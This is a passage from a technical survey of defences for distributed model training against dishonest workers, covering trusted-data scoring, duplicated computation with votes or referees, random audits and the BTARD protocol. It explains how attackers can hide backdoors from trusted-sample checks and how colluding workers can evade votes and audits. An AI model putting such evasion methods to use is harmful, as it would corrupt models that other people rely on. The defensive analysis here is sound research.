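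With b = 3, Zeno did as well as Bant and withstood even four adversaries among the five hospitals. The server discarded three updates and averaged the other two, and if one of those was honest and the other false, their mean still pointed in the right direction. Discarding four updates instead of three lowered Zeno's result under false labels from 0.950 to 0.735. Bant's main advantage is therefore that the operator does not have to choose b. Zeno's failure with b = 2 and two adversaries remains unexplained, since that setting meets Zeno's requirement.

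The geometric mean also hides some of the damage. When four of the five hospitals were adversaries, Bant's false alarm rate among healthy patients rose from 2.2% to 6.1%. For another condition, first-degree heart block, Bant detected only 67% of cases when 60% of hospitals sent reversed gradients, compared with about 82% without an attack.

Molodtsov and colleagues also mention Sageflow, a 2021 method that checks updates against a small data set on the server. They say it can handle a majority of adversaries but performs poorly when 60% of workers attack. Their main comparison does not include it, so the claim has less support than their results for the other methods.

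Scoring every update takes time. In the simulation with photographs, a round without an attack lasted about 18 seconds with plain averaging, 29 with Bant and 49 with AutoBant. On the heart recordings, Bant needed only 12% more time than plain averaging.

### When the trusted data are too few

In tests with 100 to 1,000 trusted photographs, Bant trained reliably at every sample size. AutoBant failed with 100 and was unstable with up to 200. It searches for the weights that best fit the trusted sample, so it can overfit a small one. Regatti and colleagues also found that a small sample was enough for ByGARS and that adding more examples eventually made little difference.

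In the proof that ζ(N) falls as 1/N, the error also grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters. The network in the photograph experiment has about 11 million parameters, so the bound is almost uninformative with 500 examples, and the case for such small samples rests on experiments.

A small trusted sample is most likely to mislead the server near the end of training, when the true gradient is small. Suppose the true gradient is 1.0 and single examples give values with a standard deviation of 10. With 500 trusted examples, the server's gradient has the wrong sign in about 1.3% of rounds. Once the true gradient has fallen to 0.1, it has the wrong sign in 41% of rounds. The server would need 50,000 examples to get back to 1.3%. Regatti and colleagues reduce both the learning rate and the rate at which reputations change, so that late mistakes do less harm.

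A wrong reference can be worse than having no trusted data. If the server's reference in case A is −0.2, FLTrust excludes the seven honest workers' updates and uses only the three adversaries' updates, whereas the median would return 0.9. Trusted data remove the need for an honest majority but make the result depend on one small sample.

### When the trusted data are biased

Collecting more trusted examples does not help if they come from the wrong population. If the trusted messages contain no Welsh, an update from a phone with mostly Welsh text may not lower the trusted loss. Bant would then give that phone's updates little or no weight in every round, however many English messages the server added.

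Molodtsov and colleagues criticize Zeno, Sageflow, and Cao and Lai's method for requiring a representative sample of all workers' data when those data differ. They consider this unrealistic and contrary to the purpose of federated learning. Bant instead assumes that every honest worker's gradient is close to the overall one. This is a weaker requirement, but the difference between workers' data appears in the bound as 3 · δ₁. Bant can converge with biased trusted data, but the resulting model may serve some workers badly.

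Its experiments only partly test this. The heart recordings came from a public source outside the five hospitals, so the results suggest that a moderate mismatch is tolerable. In another test, which spread the photographs unevenly among ten workers, Bant's accuracy fluctuated widely under attack, while AutoBant reached 85% to 88%. Neither test deliberately removed a group of users from the trusted data.

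Regatti and colleagues suggest getting the trusted data from public data sets, earlier data leaks or workers who volunteer it. Adversaries could be among those volunteers, and would then influence the standard by which the server judges everyone. An operator who uses volunteered data has to check the examples and their labels independently.

### Why a backdoor can pass

A trusted sample can reveal only the behavior its examples test. Suppose an update improves an image classifier in general but also contains the backdoor for cars with racing stripes. If none of the 500 trusted photographs shows such a car, the backdoor has little effect on the trusted loss. Zeno and Bant would give the update a good score because it improves the model on those photographs.

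Even an attacker whose backdoor affects the trusted examples has many ways to hide it. For a small update, the change in each example's loss depends on the inner product of the update and that example's gradient. There are only 500 such gradients but about 11 million parameters, so almost every update has a component that leaves all 500 losses nearly unchanged. An attacker who knows the trusted examples can calculate this component of the backdoor update and add only that component to an honest update.

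FLTrust limits the size of each update, but this does not remove a backdoor. Suppose each adversary sends an honest update plus a backdoor of equal length at right angles to it, and the reference points the same way as the honest updates. The cosine between the adversary's update and the reference is 0.71, so the adversary loses only 29% of its weight. With six adversaries among ten workers, the combined update contains 85% of a normal step and a backdoor 36% as long as a normal step. The model would continue to improve while the backdoor grew each round.

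The convergence bounds do not rule this out, because they concern the average loss, which a rare trigger hardly affects. The experiments do not rule it out either, because the attacks on Bant were all untargeted and the only data poisoning that Regatti and colleagues tested was mislabelled examples. Recomputing an update exactly would expose an addition of this kind, if the training data are public.

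### Why the server still needs the workers

A server with trusted data could train on them alone and ignore the workers. Regatti and colleagues in effect tested this in an experiment where all eight workers were adversaries. Their baseline then used only gradients from the 250 trusted examples, and it was less accurate than ByGARS.

The server needs far fewer examples to judge an update than to compute a good one itself. Judging an update means estimating one number, the average drop in loss, and the error of this estimate shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of examples, regardless of how many parameters the model has. For a good gradient, the server has to estimate a separate number for each of the d parameters. If a single example gives each of these estimates an error of about σ, the total error with N examples is about σ · √(d/N), or 148σ for 11 million parameters and 500 examples.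 Four honest workers with 5,000 photographs each have 40 times as many examples, which reduces this error by a factor of about 6.

Training repeatedly on the same 500 photographs also leads the model to memorize them, so its loss on them keeps falling while its accuracy on new photographs stops improving. The workers supply variety that a small sample lacks. A pattern that occurs once in 10,000 photographs has a 5% chance of appearing in a sample of 500, but a more than 99% chance of appearing in a sample of 50,000.

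Honest workers can still teach the model such a rare pattern, because their updates also improve it on common ones and so score well. An attacker can insert a backdoor the same way, through updates that also improve the model on common patterns. If the server removed everything it could not confirm with its trusted examples, it would lose the rare honest patterns along with the backdoors, and the workers could teach the model little that the server's own 500 examples did not already contain.

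## Duplicated computation, settled by vote or by referee

Two honest workers given the same batch and random seed will send identical updates, provided their hardware does the arithmetic in the same order. Any difference then proves that at least one update is false, so comparing them can expose even a backdoor that has no effect on the trusted examples.

Duplication requires data that several workers may see, and each extra copy takes as much computing as the first. If two copies differ, the server cannot tell from the mismatch which one is false. To decide, it can collect more copies and take a vote, or find the point where two workers' calculations first differ and check that point itself.

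### Voting on identical copies

In *DRACO*, Chen and colleagues divide the workers into groups, give everyone in a group the same batches, and accept the sum that most of the group sends. In this small example, six workers share six batches and worker 6 is an adversary:

| Workers | Batches that each one computes | Sums they send | Accepted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | A, B, C (gradients 0.8, 1.0, 1.3) | 3.1, 3.1, 3.1 | 3.1 |
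| 4, 5, 6 | D, E, F (gradients 0.9, 0.9, 1.1) | 2.9, 2.9, −3.0 | 2.9 |

The accepted sums add up to 6.0, and the average of 1.0 is exactly what six honest workers would have produced. If worker 6 had sent 2.8, which is close to the true value, the server would still have rejected it. The finished model is therefore identical to one trained without adversaries, so any proof that ordinary training converges still applies.

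If workers 5 and 6 are both adversaries and both send −3.0, they outvote worker 4. Each group needs 2s + 1 members to guarantee an honest majority even if all s adversaries land in it. Chen and colleagues prove that no scheme can guarantee the exact sum with fewer copies.

Tolerating five adversaries requires 11 copies of every gradient, and tolerating 30 requires 61. If 30 of 100 workers are adversaries, the group does only as much useful work as one or two workers would do without duplication. If half of the workers are adversaries, the rule requires more copies than there are workers.

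Chen and colleagues trained a large image network on 45 cloud servers, five of them adversaries. The table gives the average seconds per round.

| Method | Workers' computing | Sending | Server's combining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.6 | 28.0 | 0.1 | 29.7 |
| Copies and a vote | 21.1 | 39.4 | 7.7 | 68.2 |
| Geometric median | 1.7 | 39.7 | 212.3 | 253.8 |

Voting took only 2.3 times as long as plain averaging, although the workers computed for about 13 times as long. The total time rose less because the workers spent most of each round sending gradients. In the Covenant-72B run, where workers take 30 steps between exchanges, computing takes up a larger share of the time, so 11 copies of the computation would slow training much more.

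### Fewer copies per update

The server can use fewer copies of each computation if it accepts that some votes will go wrong. In *DETOX* (Rajput, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the server takes votes in small groups, splits the winning gradients into several sets, averages each set, and applies a robust rule to the averages. Only the false gradients that won a vote reach this stage. According to *DETOX*, roughly log(f) copies are enough to reduce these to a nearly constant number.

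This works because adversaries rarely form a majority in a small group if they are few and are assigned to groups at random. The next table gives the share of votes adversaries win in a large population if they always agree on a false value.

| Copies of each update | Votes lost if 20% are adversaries | Votes lost if 40% are adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 10% | 35% |
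| 5 | 6% | 32% |
| 7 | 3% | 29% |

When adversaries are 20% of participants, three copies of each computation halve the proportion of false gradients, but when adversaries are 40%, even seven copies reduce it by only about a quarter.

Adversaries can do even more damage if they choose which groups they join. *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) considers 15 workers in five groups of three. Two adversaries in the same group win its vote and corrupt a fifth of all gradients. Six adversaries, two in each of three groups, corrupt 60%, compared with 40% if there were no duplication. *ByzShield* also notes that the proofs for DETOX cover only shares of adversaries below 1/40.

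Their own method spreads the copies so that no two workers share more than one batch. The server arranges 25 batches in a grid of five rows and five columns, both numbered from 0 to 4, and divides the 15 workers into three teams of five, also numbered from 0 to 4. The batch in row i and column j goes to one worker in each team:

- first team: worker (i + j) mod 5
- second team: worker (2i + j) mod 5
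- third team: worker (3i + j) mod 5

Here "mod 5" means the remainder after division by five. The batch in row 1 and column 2, for example, goes to worker 3 of the first team, worker 4 of the second and worker 0 of the third. Workers in the same team share no batches, and workers from different teams share exactly one. Two adversaries can therefore outvote the honest worker on at most one batch in 25, or 4%, instead of 20%.

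### Finding the liars by who agrees with whom

*Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) goes further with a method called Aspis. The server assigns a separate batch to every possible trio of workers, which gives 455 batches for 15 workers. It then links two workers if they agree on every batch they share. Honest workers always agree, so they form a fully linked group of at least n − f members. An adversary that lies on all its batches loses its links to the honest workers, and the server excludes it.

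Colluding adversaries can avoid this by lying selectively. Suppose workers 1, 2 and 3 of seven are adversaries. They tell the truth on every batch they share with worker 7 and lie on the others. Workers 1, 2, 3 and 7 then agree with one another, and so do the honest workers 4, 5, 6 and 7. The server cannot tell which group of four is honest, so it falls back on voting on each batch and taking the median of the winning results. But the adversaries have to return honest results for some batches to keep the tie. Konstantinidis and colleagues prove that f adversaries can corrupt at most half as many batches as there are ways to choose r workers from 2f, where r is the number of copies of each batch.

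The next table gives the share of gradients that adversaries corrupt in the worst case, with 15 workers and three copies of each batch.

| Adversaries | No duplication | DETOX groups | ByzShield | Aspis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 20% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| 4 | 27% | 40% | 20% | 6% |
| 5 | 33% | 40% | 32% | 13% |
| 6 | 40% | 60% | 48% | 24% |
| 7 | 47% | 60% | 56% | 40% |

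These figures assume that the adversary sees the assignment and then chooses which workers to control, again in each round, which few real attackers could do. If six adversaries are placed at random among the 15 workers, simple votes give the wrong result on 34% of batches on average, whether the server uses DETOX groups or the ByzShield grid. The grid protects against unfavorable placements, but a server could get much of the same protection by secretly reshuffling its groups in each round.

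In training tests, the differences mattered most under strong attacks. Konstantinidis and colleagues report that when two or four of 15 workers used the A Little Is Enough attack, Aspis raised accuracy on small photographs by at least 35% on average over a plain median and DETOX. In a simpler linear regression test with six adversaries who reversed their gradients, DETOX failed in all 100 simulations, while Aspis converged within 30 rounds.

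However, Aspis requires each of the 15 workers to compute and send 91 separate gradients per round, and training took up to five times as long as with other methods. The server also has to split each round's data into 455 parts, and using that much data per round made training less effective when the attack was weak. A variant called Aspis+ uses only 35 parts and shuffles the workers in every round, so an adversary who keeps lying soon contradicts too many honest workers. In tests, it found all adversaries within about five rounds, but the adversaries were randomly placed and stayed the same for 50 rounds.

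All these methods need an honest majority. Suppose eight of the 15 workers are adversaries and agree on false gradients for every batch. In Aspis, they then form the largest linked group. The server excludes the seven honest workers as adversaries and builds its update entirely from false gradients, much as Krum picks a false update in case B.

### Settling a dispute without counting

A referee can settle a dispute without counting how many workers support each result. In *Refereed delegation of computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) consider a client that gives the same program to two or more servers and gets the correct answer if at least one is honest. If two servers start from the same state and end with different results, their computations must first differ at some step. They agree on everything before that step, so the client can repeat only that step to see which server is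 wrong.

A client with little computing power can use binary search to find the first step where the two servers disagree. It asks both servers for the program's state halfway through. If the states match, the disagreement starts in the second half, and if not, it starts in the first. For a program of 1,000 steps, the search takes about ten such questions. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum tried their protocol with commercial cloud servers and found it practical, and blockchain systems such as Arbitrum and Optimism later built on the idea.

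*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to neural networks. The state of an ordinary program may be small, but the parameters of a language model fill many gigabytes, and a single training step needs a powerful machine. The protocol therefore avoids sending states to the referee and narrows the dispute to something much smaller than a training step.

The workers send hashes instead. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one bit of the file gives a different code. Nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same code, so a worker that has sent a hash cannot swap the file later.

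### A dispute over 1,000 training steps

Suppose workers A and B both train a model for 1,000 steps from the same starting point. Worker A is honest, but worker B breaks the rules in step 637 only, by adding a small backdoor to the parameters. Their final hashes differ, and the referee has to find out why.

During training, both workers saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. A checkpoint contains the parameters and the optimizer's state, such as the running averages that momentum uses. The search for the first differing step takes three rounds:

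1. Both workers send the hashes of their ten checkpoints. The hashes match up to step 600 and differ at step 700.
2. Both run steps 601 to 700 again and send a hash for every tenth step. The hashes match at step 630 and differ at step 640.
3. Both run steps 631 to 640 again and send a hash for every step. The hashes match at step 636 and differ at step 637.

The referee has compared at most 30 pairs of hashes and has not yet done any training. Each worker has repeated 110 steps, or 11% of the job. In general, with N checkpoints at each level, a worker repeats a share of

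1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + …

of the original training. Arun and colleagues put this at under 6% for 20 checkpoints per level and under 1.1% for 100. More checkpoints need more storage. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the parameters alone take up a few hundred gigabytes with 20 checkpoints and a few terabytes with 100. Saving a hash after every step would avoid the repetition, but on the computer they used, one hash of such a model's full state took about 15 seconds.

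Repeating step 637 would still require the referee to have the whole checkpoint and a machine large enough to train the model. So the workers divide the step into operators, which are individual calculations such as multiplying two matrices. For each operator, each worker records what it does, where its inputs come from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. Both workers send hashes of these records in a fixed order, and the referee finds the first pair that differs.

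Worker B cannot replace its records with honest ones at this point, because the hash it sent for step 637 was itself a hash of all the records for that step. The referee opens the first differing pair and decides according to what differs:

| Difference between the records | How the referee decides |
|---|---|
| The type of operator or its connections | Compares both records with the model that the client specified |
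| An input | Checks it against the agreed checkpoint or the agreed output of an earlier operator |
| Only the output | Recomputes this one operator |

If worker B altered the parameters while writing them, both workers' records show the same inputs to that operator but different outputs. The referee gets the inputs from the workers, repeats the calculation, and finds that worker A's output is correct. If worker B instead inserted an extra operator to add the backdoor, the referee can see without computing anything that the operator does not belong to the model.

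Arun and colleagues estimate that recomputing an operator takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The largest operators can be split into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory. An ordinary laptop could therefore act as referee for a model it could not train.

### What one honest worker guarantees

With more than two workers, the referee groups workers who claim the same result and settles disputes between groups one pair at a time. If nine colluding workers send the same false result and a tenth sends the correct one, the referee has one dispute to settle and the tenth worker wins it. A majority vote among the same ten would accept the false result, nine to one.

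The referee also ends up with proof that the losing workers were wrong, which an operator could use to ban them or keep their deposits. It gets no proof that the winning result is correct. Arun and colleagues note that if every worker is dishonest, the referee still rejects all the results but one and accepts a wrong one. If all the workers send the same false result, there is no dispute to settle.

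The guarantee requires at least twice the original computation, because at least two workers do the whole job. Arun and colleagues put the total at less than ten times the original, including the overhead of making the arithmetic reproducible. Cryptographic proofs would let a single untrusted worker show that it computed correctly, but producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation. Proving a single training step of a network with 125 million parameters takes about 15 minutes.

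The one-honest-worker idea also works for judging finished models. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) studies a client who must choose the better of two models when checking an answer is expensive, for instance because it takes a laboratory experiment. The client sends test questions to two helpers, at least one of whom is honest, and both report the models' answers and the correct ones. If the helpers disagree, the client checks one disputed answer itself and relies on the helper who reported it correctly, so it needs only one expensive check however many questions it asks. When the two models are almost equally good, though, the helpers may need an impractical amount of computing to tell them apart.

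### Votes and referees when most workers are adversaries

Suppose 60% of a large population are adversaries and the server picks workers at random for each update. With three copies and a vote, the false value wins if at least two of the three workers are adversaries, which has a probability of

3 · 0.6² · 0.4 + 0.6³ = 64.8%.

With two copies and a referee, the server accepts a false update only if both workers are adversaries, which has a probability of 0.6², or 36%. A referee therefore works much better than a vote and needs one copy fewer.

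| Copies | False result wins the vote | No copy is honest, so the referee fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | no majority if they differ | 36% |
| 3 | 65% | 22% |
| 5 | 68% | 8% |
| 7 | 71% | 3% |

Adding copies makes a vote less reliable when adversaries are a majority, but it always makes a referee more reliable. With ten copies, the referee's risk of failure falls to 0.6%. If the server knows there are at most f adversaries, f + 1 copies rule out failure. In case B, with six adversaries among ten workers, seven copies are enough, whereas a vote would need 13.

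Seven copies of everything would be wasteful, but two may be enough if the server also uses a robust rule. With two copies and a referee, about 36% of the accepted updates are false, so honest updates are a majority again and the median can work. That share varies from round to round, though. If the server accepts ten updates per round, at least half of them are false in 27% of rounds, compared with about 0.3% of rounds if it accepts 100. The median would also let small hidden biases through.

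A vote gives its result at once, while a dispute takes several exchanges. The delay matters little if a client delegates a whole training job and checks it at the end, but in shared training every worker needs the new parameters before it can begin the next round. A dispute over a single gradient can begin at the level of operators, but if the update covers 30 steps, the workers must first find the step where their results first differ. The server could instead leave out the disputed update and continue, but then an adversary could remove an honest worker's contribution by disagreeing with it.

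The figure of 36% also assumes that the workers in a pair are independent. Arun and colleagues warn that workers who rent machines in the same data centre may share the same faults, and that a referee needs workers who are unlikely to collude. Colluding adversaries can check whether they hold the same batch, send matching false updates when they do, and behave honestly otherwise. No dispute then reaches the server and it bans no one, so the share of false updates stays at 36% for the whole run unless someone outside the pair recomputes some of them.

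## Random audits that recompute updates

A trusted machine can expose colluding workers who send matching false updates by recomputing the update from the same model, batch and random seed. Auditing every update would double the work, but auditing a random tenth adds only 10%. As long as workers cannot tell in advance which updates the auditor will pick, a worker risks being caught each time it sends a false one.

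### Spot checks in volunteer computing

Volunteer computing projects faced this problem before distributed training did. SETI@home used hundreds of thousands of volunteers' computers to search radio telescope recordings for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. Its managers caught some volunteers claiming credit for work they had not done to rise in the project's rankings.

In *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, Sarmenta studied how a computing project could cope with workers who submit wrong results on purpose. In his scheme, a central computer checks each result with probability q. If a result is wrong, the computer bans the worker, discards everything that worker has submitted and has others redo it. With these checks, the project takes about 1/(1 − q) times as long, or 1.11 times if q is 10%, whereas voting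 at least doubles the time.

A saboteur who falsifies everything will soon lose its place, so it does better to cheat occasionally. Suppose it receives w pieces of work and falsifies each with probability s. It survives all the checks with probability (1 − q · s)^w, which is close to e^(−q·s·w), and its false results remain only if it survives. The most harmful choice is s = 1/(q · w), at which it can expect one of its false results to be checked. With this choice, the share of wrong results in the finished project is at most about

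(saboteurs / honest workers) / (q · w · e), where e ≈ 2.718.

If the central computer checks 10% of results and each worker handles 50 pieces, saboteurs can corrupt at most 1.8% of the results when they are a fifth of the workers and 11% when they are 60%. With 500 pieces per worker, the limit for 60% saboteurs falls to about 1.1%. Sarmenta's simulated examples had at most 20% saboteurs, but the formula does not require an honest majority, because the central computer relies on its own checks.

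Random auditing needs effective bans. If saboteurs can return under new names after l pieces of work, the limit becomes their share divided by q · l. If q = 10% and saboteurs change names after every ten pieces, the limit equals their share, so the formula no longer guarantees any protection.

Sarmenta found that spot checks beat voting if an error rate of about 1% is acceptable and more than about 5% of workers are saboteurs. For much lower error rates, he combined the two methods. The computer estimates how likely each result is to be correct, based on how many checks its senders have passed and how many workers agree. It has more workers repeat the job until the estimate is high enough. To reach one error in a million with 20% saboteurs, voting alone would take more than 32 times as long as a project with no protection. In a simulation with 200 workers, the combination took about three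 times as long.

A volunteer project can discard a saboteur's old results and keep everyone else's. In training, each round starts from a model that already contains the earlier updates, so removing an old false update means going back to a model saved before that update and repeating every round since.

Audits are easier to keep secret in training than they were in some volunteer projects. Those projects sent out test jobs whose answers they already knew, which fails if saboteurs learn to recognize the test jobs. A training server can choose which updates to audit after they arrive, so workers can't tell beforehand which ones will be checked.

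### How soon an audit catches an adversary

Suppose a trusted auditor recomputes each update with probability p, independently of the others, and bans the sender if the update is false. An adversary that always cheats lasts 1/p updates on average. One that cheats k times avoids detection with probability (1 − p)^k.

| Audit rate p | Average false updates until the ban | Chance of escaping after 10 false updates | False updates needed for a 99% chance of a ban |
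|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 90% | 459 |
| 5% | 20 | 60% | 90 |
| 10% | 10 | 35% | 44 |
| 20% | 5 | 11% | 21 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.1% | 7 |

An adversary that cheats less often still sends an average of 1/p false updates before an audit catches it, where p is the audit rate. If it lies in one round out of ten, it stays in the run ten times as long as if it lied in every round. The audit rate therefore limits how many false updates an identity can send, but the adversary can still choose when to send them.

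In case B, six adversaries face four honest workers. If the auditor checks 10% of updates and all six cheat in every round, the expected number of adversaries after t rounds is 6 · 0.9^t. It falls to 4.4 after three rounds and 3.9 after four, so on average the honest workers then outnumber them. Any particular run may take longer:

| Rounds | Expected adversaries left | Chance that honest workers are a majority |
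|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0% |
| 4 | 3.9 | 34% |
| 6 | 3.2 | 60% |
| 10 | 2.1 | 88% |
| 13 | 1.5 | 96% |

The last adversary leaves after about 24 rounds on average. Comparing updates with each other could not have achieved this, because adversaries were the majority at the start.

### Damage before the ban

The six adversaries send about 60 false updates before the auditor bans them all. If the server waits for each audit before using an update, it uses only 54 of these, but every round takes longer. Auditing during the next round avoids this delay, but the server has already applied the false update to the model by the time the auditor finds it.

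With plain averaging and false updates of −1.0, the model moves backwards by about half an honest step over the first four rounds and is back where it started after nine, if the actual number of adversaries equals the expected number. With the median, it moves back four steps in the first four rounds, then recovers faster and returns to its starting point after about nine. Without adversaries, it would have moved forward nine steps in nine rounds.

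Nine lost rounds hardly matter in a run of thousands. An adversary could do far more damage by sending −1,000 once, with a 90% chance of escaping the audit. Random audits therefore also need a limit on update size. A backdoor is harder to limit, because one participant may be able to plant it in a single round. If an audit later exposes that participant, the operator has to restore a model saved before the false update to be sure of removing the backdoor.

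The best audit rate depends on which kind of damage the operator fears. In case B, each false update of −1.0 replaces an honest one of about 1.0, so it costs the equivalent of two honest updates. In a run of T rounds with n workers and f adversaries, auditing costs p · n · T computations and the adversaries cost about 2f/p. The total is smallest when

p = √(2f/(n · T)).

For 10,000 rounds in case B, the best audit rate is p = 1.1%, and audits and damage together use up about 2% of the run. At p = 10%, they would use up about 10%, nearly all of it for audits. But at the lower rate, the expected number of adversaries stays above four for more than 36 rounds, which is plenty of time to insert a backdoor. The higher rate is worth using if a backdoor would be serious.

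### Auditing whole rounds

*Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* (Gupta and Vaidya, 2019) describes a method that checks either all the updates in a round or none. Once the updates arrive, the server checks them with probability q before using them. In the main version, other workers do the recomputing. The server has f + 1 workers compute each gradient, and if their results differ, it has f more compute it and takes a vote.

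The vote requires an honest majority. However, most rounds need no extra work, so the expected share of computed gradients that goes into the model is at least

1 − q · 2f/(2f + 1).

With 30 adversaries among 100 workers and a q = 10% chance of checking each iteration, the server uses an average of 90% of the gradients that workers compute. With *DRACO*, which requires a vote on every gradient, it would use one in 61, or 1.6%. Gupta and Vaidya also suggest that the server could recompute the gradients itself, and the checks would then work with any number of adversaries.

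In case B, one trusted check of a whole round would catch all six adversaries if they all cheated in that round. At q = 10%, catching them all takes ten rounds on average, compared with 24 for individual audits. But the result depends on a single draw per round, so after 13 rounds there is still a 25% chance that the server has not checked anything. With individual audits, honest workers still lack a majority at that point in only 4% of cases. Adversaries can also take turns cheating, so that each check catches only one.

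Gupta and Vaidya propose adjusting q during training, with more checks while the loss is high and fewer as it falls. They reason that an adversary who eventually stops cheating does no lasting harm, because training converges from any starting point. This holds if training continues indefinitely, but in a finite run, an adversary who waits for the last round has a 1 − q chance of escaping detection. The operator could check every update in the last 100 rounds, which would add only 1% to the computation for a run of 10,000 rounds.

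They also suggest checking unusual updates more often than others. This would catch crude attacks sooner in case A, but in case B the four honest updates are the unusual ones. A trusted check would show the server that these were correct, but would leave it less time to check the false ones.

### When a deposit deters cheating

If workers pay a deposit, an audit that exposes a false update can cost the sender money as well as its place. Suppose a worker spends c on computing an update and receives a payment R for it. If it sends an invented update instead, it saves c, but with probability p it loses both the payment and its deposit D. Cheating is unprofitable if

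p · (R + D) > c, or D > c/p − R.

With a cost of $1, a payment of $1.20 and an audit rate of 10%, any deposit above $8.80 is enough. At an audit rate of 1%, the deposit has to exceed $98.80. A worker banned by the operator also loses future earnings, so a smaller deposit may be enough in practice. This reasoning applies to workers who cheat to save computation, like the SETI@home volunteers who wanted credit without doing the work.

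A saboteur cares about the damage, and to them the deposit is only a price. If the server audits before using an update, an adversary gets (1 − p)/p false updates into the model on average before it loses the deposit. Each of these costs

D · p/(1 − p),

or about $11 with a $100 deposit and an audit rate of 10%, before counting any payments the adversary receives. The six adversaries in case B would lose $600 in exchange for about 54 false updates.

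If a single false update can plant a backdoor worth V to the attacker, the deposit must exceed V · (1 − p)/p to deter the attack, where p is the audit rate. For a backdoor worth $10,000 and an audit rate of 10%, that is $90,000 per worker, which few honest volunteers would pay. Raising the audit rate to 50% lowers the necessary deposit to $10,000, but auditing then adds 50% to the cost of training. Neither deposit would deter an attacker who values the damage at millions.

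### Audits without a trusted server

Gorbunov and colleagues built random audits into their system without a server, which they call BTARD (Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce). The workers audit one another. Gorbunov and colleagues present clipping as the defence against large false changes and audits as the defence against a long series of small ones. A round works as follows:

1. Each worker computes a gradient on a batch that a public random seed determines. It cuts the gradient into n parts and commits to them by broadcasting a hash of each.
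2. It sends the first part to worker 1, the second to worker 2, and so on. Each worker combines the copies of its part with CenteredClip, broadcasts a hash of the result and then sends the result to everyone.
3. The workers jointly draw a random number.
4. They use it to test whether each part of the gradient has the correct combined value.
5. The same number selects m auditors and assigns a worker to each. Instead of computing its own gradient for the next round, an auditor recomputes the gradient of its assigned worker and compares hashes.
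6. If the hashes differ, the auditor accuses the worker. Everyone else then recomputes that gradient and bans the accused worker if it was false or the accuser if it was correct.

For the rule that a false accuser suffers the penalty, Gorbunov and colleagues cite the Code of Hammurabi.

The random draw in step 3 extends a 1983 method for tossing a coin over the telephone. Every worker chooses a random string and broadcasts a hash of it. Once all the hashes have arrived, the workers reveal their strings and combine them bit by bit. Nobody can change a string after seeing the others, so one honest worker is enough to make the result unpredictable. The draw also sets the seeds for the next round's batches, so adversaries can't choose data that suits them.

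The test in step 4 relies on the fact that when CenteredClip has finished, the workers' pulls on the result, each clipped to the maximum length, add up to zero. In case A with a clipping radius of 0.3, the correct result is 0.85, because the honest workers pull it up by a total of 0.90 and the three adversaries pull it down by the same amount. If the worker responsible for this part claimed a result of 0.5, the pulls would add up to 1.2 instead of zero, and the test would detect the false result.

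For a part with millions of numbers, each worker reports only how far its pull points in a randomly chosen direction. The worker that combined the part commits to its result before the direction is chosen, so it can't choose an error that avoids detection in that direction. Accomplices could misreport their pulls to make the sum zero, but an honest auditor who checks one of them would notice.

Sometimes only one worker can see a violation, for example when an adversary sends it data that do not match the hash. That worker cannot prove the violation to the others, so BTARD lets it remove the sender on the condition that it leaves too. If adversaries are a minority, they cannot gain by abusing this rule. For example, if one of seven adversaries uses it to remove one of nine honest workers, six adversaries and eight honest workers remain, and the adversaries' share falls from 43.8% to 42.9%.

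These checks require little communication because the extra messages do not get longer as the model grows. In a test with a language model, clipping added less than 3% to the time per round, or less than 4% during an attack.

### What bans add to the proof

Gorbunov and colleagues prove that their method reaches a point where the gradient has length ε after a number of rounds proportional to

L · Δ/ε² + L · Δ · σ²/(n · ε⁴) + f · σ²/(m · ε²).

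Δ is how far the initial loss is above its lowest possible value, L limits how quickly the gradient changes, and σ² is the variance of honest gradients. Only the last term depends on the number of adversaries f, and more auditors make it smaller. Halving ε multiplies this term by 4 but the middle term by 16, so the adversaries matter relatively little if the training is accurate enough. Bans make this possible by limiting how often each adversary can cheat. Under a robust rule without bans, the same adversaries can attack in every round.

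The proof assumes that adversaries make up at most about 10% of the workers and that everyone knows how many of them attack in each round. Without that knowledge, the last term becomes n times as large. The proof also makes a small error in taking the chance of catching a cheating adversary in a given round to be at least m/n. Some of the auditors are adversaries themselves, so the chance is lower at the start. With at most 10% adversaries, correcting this changes a constant by about a tenth and does not affect the conclusion.

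### Tests with almost half of the workers adversarial

The experiments used a far larger share of adversaries than the 10% that the proof covers. In the main one, 16 workers, seven of them adversaries, trained a network on small photographs. The network reached 93.5% accuracy without attacks. The adversaries behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked in every step until the others banned them. Adversaries who became auditors never accused anyone.

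They tried seven attacks. In two, they sent either reversed gradients or vectors in a shared random direction, magnified 1,000 times. In the other five, they trained on false labels, sent gradients that were 1,000 steps old, or used two attacks described earlier, inner product manipulation (at two strengths) and A Little Is Enough.

With strong clipping, one auditor per round was enough against every attack except A Little Is Enough, which required two. The honest workers usually banned all seven adversaries within 150 steps, and the model quickly regained its pre-attack accuracy. Two auditors out of 16 workers use an eighth of the total computing power. The median, the geometric median and CenteredClip on a trusted server failed against most attacks. Without an attack, strong clipping lowered BTARD's final accuracy by 0.6%.

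Adversaries who attacked only every tenth step stayed longer but did less damage at any one time. In that case, a single auditor was enough to counter all the attacks. Starting the attack at step 10,000 made little difference.

Gorbunov and colleagues also trained a language model, ALBERT-large, on 64 machines, with 31 adversaries and four auditors per round. The honest workers banned all 31 adversaries within 100 to 150 steps, and after about 150 steps the training loss had caught up with that of a run without attacks. The researchers tried only two attacks at this scale and ran each once.

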